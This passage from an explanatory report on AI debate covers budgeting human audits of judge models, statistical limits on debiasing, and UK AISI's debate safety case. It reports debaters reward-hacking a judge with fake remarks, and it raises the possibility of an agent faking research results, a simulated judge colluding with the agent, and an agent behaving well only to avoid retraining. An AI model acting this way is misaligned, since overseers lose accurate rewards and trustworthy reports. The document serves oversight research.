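These totals support the claim that people can't supply the rewards directly. They are less useful as estimates of what human-judged training would require, because none of the researchers tried to limit the number of judgments. They had no reason to, since 50,000 judgments cost $3.

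### From machine judges to people

A frozen judge that stays reliable for longer saves human time because people have to correct it with new verdicts less often. This is the most direct way Kenton and colleagues' result bears on human feedback bandwidth. In their baseline, the impersonation trick took over within the first third of the run, so people would have had to notice it and retrain the judge by then. Debate gave them more time, though nobody has measured how many human hours this saves.

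None of these experiments collected human verdicts on the debates. They used an answer key as the standard, and the judges relied on instructions and earlier training. The results therefore concern whether a judge model can stay close to the truth, and they leave open how many human verdicts it would take to build a judge that stays close to what people want. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a developer may use last year's model to judge this year's. Their set-up would then be a small-scale version of what developers do, but human judgment would enter only through the older model's training.

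The comparison is weaker if the judge model is meant to stand in for a person. The judge and debaters in that experiment had similar designs and training, while people have different weaknesses from models. Few people would mistake Alice's imaginary judge for their own opinion, but many might believe an invented quotation if they had no time to check it. A word limit that suits one judge model may also be wrong for people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, longer arguments seemed to sway human judges too, but the size of the effect was too uncertain to estimate.

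Mathematics is also an unusual subject for testing a weak judge. The verdict depended only on Alice's final answer, which could be right even if Bob exposed a flaw in her reasoning, so the judge had to solve the problem to be sure. This gives up much of the advantage that debate has in theory, where the judge needs to check only one step. A protocol that rewarded sound reasoning might therefore do better than these results suggest. However, mathematics has definite answers, and in a dispute about values or research priorities a judge would have less basis for rejecting an argument that merely sounded good.

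Developers will also find the game harder to set up without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues chose their word limits and slowed the learning rate after seeing some runs go wrong, and they used the key to identify those runs. On a task without one, a run in which Bob wins by bluster could produce the same rewards as a run in which he wins by finding real errors, and someone would have to read the debates to tell them apart.

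## How to spend a small budget of human judgments

Suppose people have 100 hours to judge debates, enough for 600 verdicts at ten minutes each. If a training run has 500,000 debates, that is less than one verdict for every 800 debates. These are too few to serve as the rewards, but people can use them to check, correct or retrain the judge model.

### Random audits

The simplest plan is to pick 600 debates at random and compare people's verdicts with the judge model's. If the two agree on 80 percent of the debates, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600), or 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate of agreement is probably between 77 and 83 percent. The precision is about the same whether the run has 5,000 debates or 5 million.

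It is harder to tell whether 80 percent agreement is good. Suppose people are right 84 percent of the time, as they were in Michael and colleagues' debates. If errors were independent, two such people would agree only 73 percent of the time, and a judge model that agreed with them 80 percent of the time would be right about 94 percent of the time. If the model shares people's mistakes, it could be much less accurate. Developers can measure how often people agree by having a second person judge some of the debates. Doing this for 100 debates would use a sixth of the budget.

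The agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors raise or lower a system's score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a judge with 80 percent agreement can overstate or understate the score by as much as 20 points. In one demonstration, they used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 was right 84 percent of the time, yet this key ranked Claude Sonnet above hypothetical versions of it with some mistakes corrected. Such a key penalizes a better system whenever it correctly answers a question that GPT-4 got wrong. Auditors should therefore record whether the judge accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one in each disagreement, which takes no extra time.

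Like a random sample of training labels, a random audit can easily miss a rare kind of dispute.

### Debates that leave the judge models unsure

Active selection means choosing the debates whose human verdicts should improve the judge model most. Developers can train several judge models and send people the debates on which the models' verdicts differ, or use one model and pick the debates where its predicted probability of a win for either side is closest to 50 percent.

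Suppose a person judges debates correctly 84 percent of the time. When the judge model gives each debater an even chance, the person's verdict provides 0.37 bits of information about who deserved to win. When the model gives one debater a 95 percent chance and is well calibrated, the verdict provides only 0.08 bits. Using the 600 verdicts on debates where the model is uncertain would therefore provide several times as much information, if people are as accurate on those debates as on the others. They may not be, since debates that are hard for the models may also be hard for people.

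Experiments on active selection have had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues chose the comparisons on which several reward predictors disagreed most, and found that this made performance worse on some tasks. Asghari and colleagues needed only a tenth as many human judgments, but this can't be credited to selection alone, because their method also updated the models continually.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) separates the effect of choosing good questions from the effect of correcting a judge's bias. The task was to find the best few items in a set using 120 comparisons by a Llama model. Recall is the share of those items that the method found.

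| | Ordinary choice of comparisons | Comparisons chosen to settle the top places |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's bias ignored | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Judge's bias modelled | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Choosing comparisons better hardly helped until the method also accounted for bias, because without that it only made a wrong ranking more precise. The budget consisted of machine comparisons, so the figures don't show how many human verdicts a developer would save.

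Reward hacking is the hardest case for active selection. Alice's fake remarks led Kenton and colleagues' judge to vote for her wrong answers, and several judge models with the same weakness would have agreed with one another. Developers who send people only the uncertain debates could miss a trick that makes every model confident. Reserving part of the budget for random audits guards against this.

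### Combining human and machine ratings

Developers can also use the judge model's verdict when the model is confident and a person's verdict when it isn't. Suppose a test requires verdicts on 3,000 debates. The judge model is right on 88 percent of the 2,400 debates where it is most confident and 48 percent of the other 600, which makes 80 percent overall.

| Who judges the 600 debates | Overall accuracy |
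|---|---|
| The judge model alone | 80.0% |
| People who are right 84% of the time, on 600 random debates | 80.8% |
| People who are right 84% of the time, on the 600 least certain | 87.2% |
| People who are right 58.6% of the time, on the 600 least certain | 82.1% |

The gain from human judgments depends on how accurate people are on the debates they receive and what share of debates they can judge. In a run of 500,000 debates, replacing 600 machine verdicts with human ones would change about one reward in 800, so the human verdicts would have to improve the judge model to make much difference.

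Finding the right confidence threshold also takes human time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment that tested whether any threshold let such a combination beat both human and AI ratings on their own. This required people to rate all 1,918 examples without help. The 475 participants each rated 42 examples at about 25 an hour, for a total of nearly 800 hours. A developer with 100 hours would have to choose the threshold from a much smaller sample.

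An audit can use a model's stated confidence without assuming it is accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, group a model's answers by stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. The estimate of the model's accuracy is valid even if the model is badly overconfident, because confidence only determines how the answers are grouped.

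They tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using the answer key to simulate human checks. With 200 checks divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8, so grouping the answers improved precision about as much as adding a quarter more checks. Dividing the checks equally among the groups raised the error to 4.6 points, because too many checks went to small groups. An audit that concentrates on low-confidence answers can therefore be less precise than a random one.

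### Refreshing the judge model during training

People have to keep judging throughout training because the debaters change, so a developer with 600 verdicts has to decide how often to check.

Six rounds of 100 verdicts would each measure agreement with a standard error of 4 points. If agreement fell from 80 to 70 percent between two rounds, the drop would be 1.6 times its standard error, and the developer might attribute it to chance. With two rounds of 300 verdicts, the same drop would be 2.8 times its standard error, but half the run might pass before anyone noticed it.

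Some failures can be detected with far fewer verdicts, because a person who reads a debate can notice more than who won. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, anyone who spent half an hour reading three of Alice's solutions after the first third of training would almost certainly have found a fake remark. If a trick appears in only 5 percent of debates, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including it, and reading them takes ten hours. Frequent small audits therefore work well for tricks that people recognise on sight, but detecting a gradual loss of accuracy takes hundreds of verdicts.

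Once people have found a trick that debaters use to fool the judge model, they can label examples of it and retrain the judge. The debaters may then find another trick, so a developer shouldn't spend the whole budget on the first one. Nobody has measured how many human verdicts this retraining takes in debate, or how long the fix lasts.

### Asking judges for more than a winner

Irving and colleagues proposed several changes to what the judge reports, without testing them.

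Judges could give a graded score for how clearly a debater won. If this takes only a few seconds more, the budget still covers 600 debates. The experiments on confidence ratings give some idea of the benefit. Using the ratings raised the information per judge by about 40 percent in the debates about scientific claims, which would make 600 graded verdicts worth about 840 ungraded ones. The ratings would have added nothing in the detective stories.

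Irving and colleagues point out that noisy binary verdicts can also serve as a graded score, as the eight votes from Kenton and colleagues' judge did. With eight human votes per debate, the budget would cover only 75 debates.

**Verdicts on single statements.** If a judge spent one minute on each of ten statements instead of ten minutes on the whole debate, the budget would produce 6,000 labels. These would help with credit assignment only if people can judge a statement by itself. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

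Errors also accumulate, as they do in amplification. If people judge each of ten true statements correctly 95 percent of the time, and err independently, they accept all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Judgments of individual statements are better for locating mistakes than for deciding who won.

If speaking first or last is an advantage, the debaters can debate the same question twice, swapping the speaking order. The judge reads both debates and decides who did better overall. This removes the advantage but doubles the reading, so 100 hours of judging would cover 300 questions instead of 600.

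Developers can first check whether they need to correct for speaking order. If they assign the order at random, they can estimate the first speaker's win rate from 600 ordinary verdicts with a standard error of 2 percentage points. A large advantage would be obvious, and a small one would mostly add noise, since each debater speaks first about equally often. Alternatively, the debaters could make their statements simultaneously. This gives the judge nothing extra to read, but it may make the game harder to learn. With graded scores, the judge could also give one side a fixed number of extra points, as in Go.

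### Why debiasing "won't beat twice the data"

An audit shows how the judge model's verdicts differ from people's, and statisticians can use that difference to correct a much larger set of machine verdicts. Suppose the judge model accepts 68 percent of Alice's answers across 50,000 debates. In the 600 audited debates, people accept 12 percentage points more of her answers than the model does. The corrected estimate is then 80 percent:

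estimate = average machine score + average of (human score − machine score)

The first average comes from all the debates and the second from the audited ones. A refined version gives the machine scores less weight when they predict human verdicts poorly, so with a well-chosen weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on human verdicts alone.

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human verdicts this can save. They treat the human verdicts as the truth. Their main result applies when the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated system's own score:

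0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ score

Under this condition, no unbiased method can do better than using twice as many human verdicts alone, however many machine verdicts it has.

The reasoning has two parts. Let ρ be the correlation between human and machine scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that machine scores can multiply the value of the human verdicts by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The machine scores account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human scores, and only more human verdicts can reduce the uncertainty about the rest. Whenever the condition holds, ρ² is provably at most one half. If Alice and the judge are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, measuring the judge's mistakes well enough to correct for them takes nearly as much work as measuring Alice's accuracy directly.

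The saving is often much smaller. In this example, if the judge is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, ρ² is 0.26 and the factor is 1.36. The 600 verdicts would be as informative as 816, and the standard error would fall from 1.6 to 1.4 points. If the judge's only mistake were rejecting right answers, the factor would be 1.6. Dorner and colleagues found similarly limited savings in experiments on two benchmarks. With yes-or-no machine scores, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a far weaker one, and it was often well below two. Asking the judge for a probability raised the factor, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was at least as good as the judge.

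The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task, which is what debate is supposed to achieve. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the evaluated system's mistakes, the maximum factor is 2/ε. Suppose hearing Bob's critiques reduces the judge's errors from 20 to 5 percent while Alice is still wrong 20 percent of the time. The maximum rises from 2 to 8. With evenly spread errors, the actual factor is about 3.7, so 600 verdicts would be worth more than 2,200. A protocol that makes the judge more accurate therefore also increases the value of each human audit.

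This result concerns evaluation, where the goal is to estimate a fixed system's average score from randomly chosen examples. It sets no limit on how many human verdicts training needs. A judge that adds ten points to every score makes the estimated average ten points too high, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so it can be a good source of rewards. In training, unlike in evaluation, the debaters also adapt to the judge, so a correction based on earlier debates may be wrong for later ones.

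### When a machine judge makes an audit cheaper

Choi and colleagues compare two ways to measure a system's accuracy. In a direct audit, people check a random sample of its answers. In a judge-assisted audit, people check answers only to estimate a machine judge's error rates, and the judge then rates a much larger sample.

Let θ be the system's accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and α the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge accepts a share q = sθ + α(1 − θ) of all answers. One human verdict costs c_H and one machine verdict c_L. The judge-assisted audit is cheaper at the same precision when

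(√A + √(D × c_L / c_H))² < θ(1 − θ)

where

A = [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (s − α)²

D = q(1 − q) / (s − α)²

A is the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and only human verdicts can reduce it. D is the uncertainty from rating a limited number of answers. Both grow quickly as s and α get closer, because a judge that accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates provides little information.

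Suppose θ is 0.8, a human verdict costs $10 and a machine verdict costs one cent. A direct audit with 600 human verdicts costs $6,000. The table shows what a judge-assisted audit needs for the same precision.

| | Judge right 80% of the time (s = 0.8, α = 0.2) | Judge right 95% of the time (s = 0.95, α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.444 | 0.059 |
| D | 0.604 | 0.219 |
| Left side of the condition | 0.478 | 0.066 |
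| Right side, θ(1 − θ) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Human verdicts | about 1,730 | about 230 |
| Human hours | 288 | 39 |
| Total cost | $17,900 | $2,500 |

With the weaker judge, the machine-assisted audit takes almost three times as many human hours as working without the machine. Free machine verdicts wouldn't change this, because A alone is larger than 0.16. With the better judge, the audit saves about 60 percent of the human hours.

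Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, and only six of the 56 pairings met the condition, even when machine verdicts were treated as free. On a second benchmark, which included images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84 percent of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human verdicts as a direct audit. In the six successful pairings, the machine judge saved money only if a human verdict cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pairing. At $10 per human verdict, it would save money in five of the six.

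These figures make machine judges look less useful than they are. The judge-assisted method uses human verdicts only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the direct evidence they give about the system's accuracy. If people judge a random sample, a developer can use both kinds of evidence. In the example with the 80 percent judge and unlimited machine verdicts, a human verdict used only to estimate the judge's error rates is worth 0.36 of one used to measure accuracy directly. Using it for both makes it worth 1.36, the same factor as in the debiasing calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared these approaches in simulations. With a judge that was right 60 percent of the time, the kind of correction Choi and colleagues use gave confidence intervals roughly ten times as wide as those from the best methods.

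A weak judge model is a poor replacement for a direct audit but can still add a little to one. Choi and colleagues' judges saw only the question, the options and the chosen answer. A judge that reads a debate might separate right answers from wrong ones more reliably, and we can use the condition to calculate how much that would help.

### Human input in UK AISI's safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of one to show what a developer relying on debate would have to prove. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research,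 for instance by faking results.

The argument has four steps: debate training has taught the agent to play the game well, the game rewards correct answers, the agent stays honest during deployment, and its few remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. The second step depends on good human input, because nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly. UK AISI worries mainly about systematic errors in that input, since it expects random ones to average out over training.

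A simulated human judge decides the debates, so the developer has to argue separately that people make few systematic errors and that the simulation adds few of its own. UK AISI suggests using trial debates on questions with known answers to test the first claim, though good results there may not carry over to other questions. The main worry about the second claim is that the simulator might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The simulator can be less capable than the agent, so tests might show that it couldn't do this.

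Training continues during deployment because the agent will meet new situations, and because it might have behaved well in training only to avoid being changed. Debate evaluates every answer and action, and the developer retrains the agent after every k steps. If ρ now stands for the most harm a single decision can do, and the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T steps grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. Retraining half as often doubles that limit. The approach is therefore suitable only where a few bad decisions would do little damage.

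UK AISI doesn't state a rate of human labelling, and its plan doesn't imply one, because the simulated judge can decide every debate. People could hardly judge them all. If the agent took 1,000 actions in a 12-hour run, judging a ten-minute debate about each would take 167 hours, while UK AISI expects such a run to replace one or two weeks of human work, or about 40 to 80 hours.

The developer could instead use a budget of 600 verdicts to test the simulator. If people checked 600 random debates and never found it misrepresenting human judgment, the developer could be 95 percent confident that it does so in fewer than 0.5 percent of similar debates. But the agent's debates will change as it keeps training, so the developer would have to repeat the test. Dividing the budget among 50 tests would leave 12 verdicts for each, and a test that found no errors would then show, with the same confidence,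 only that the error rate is below about 22 percent.
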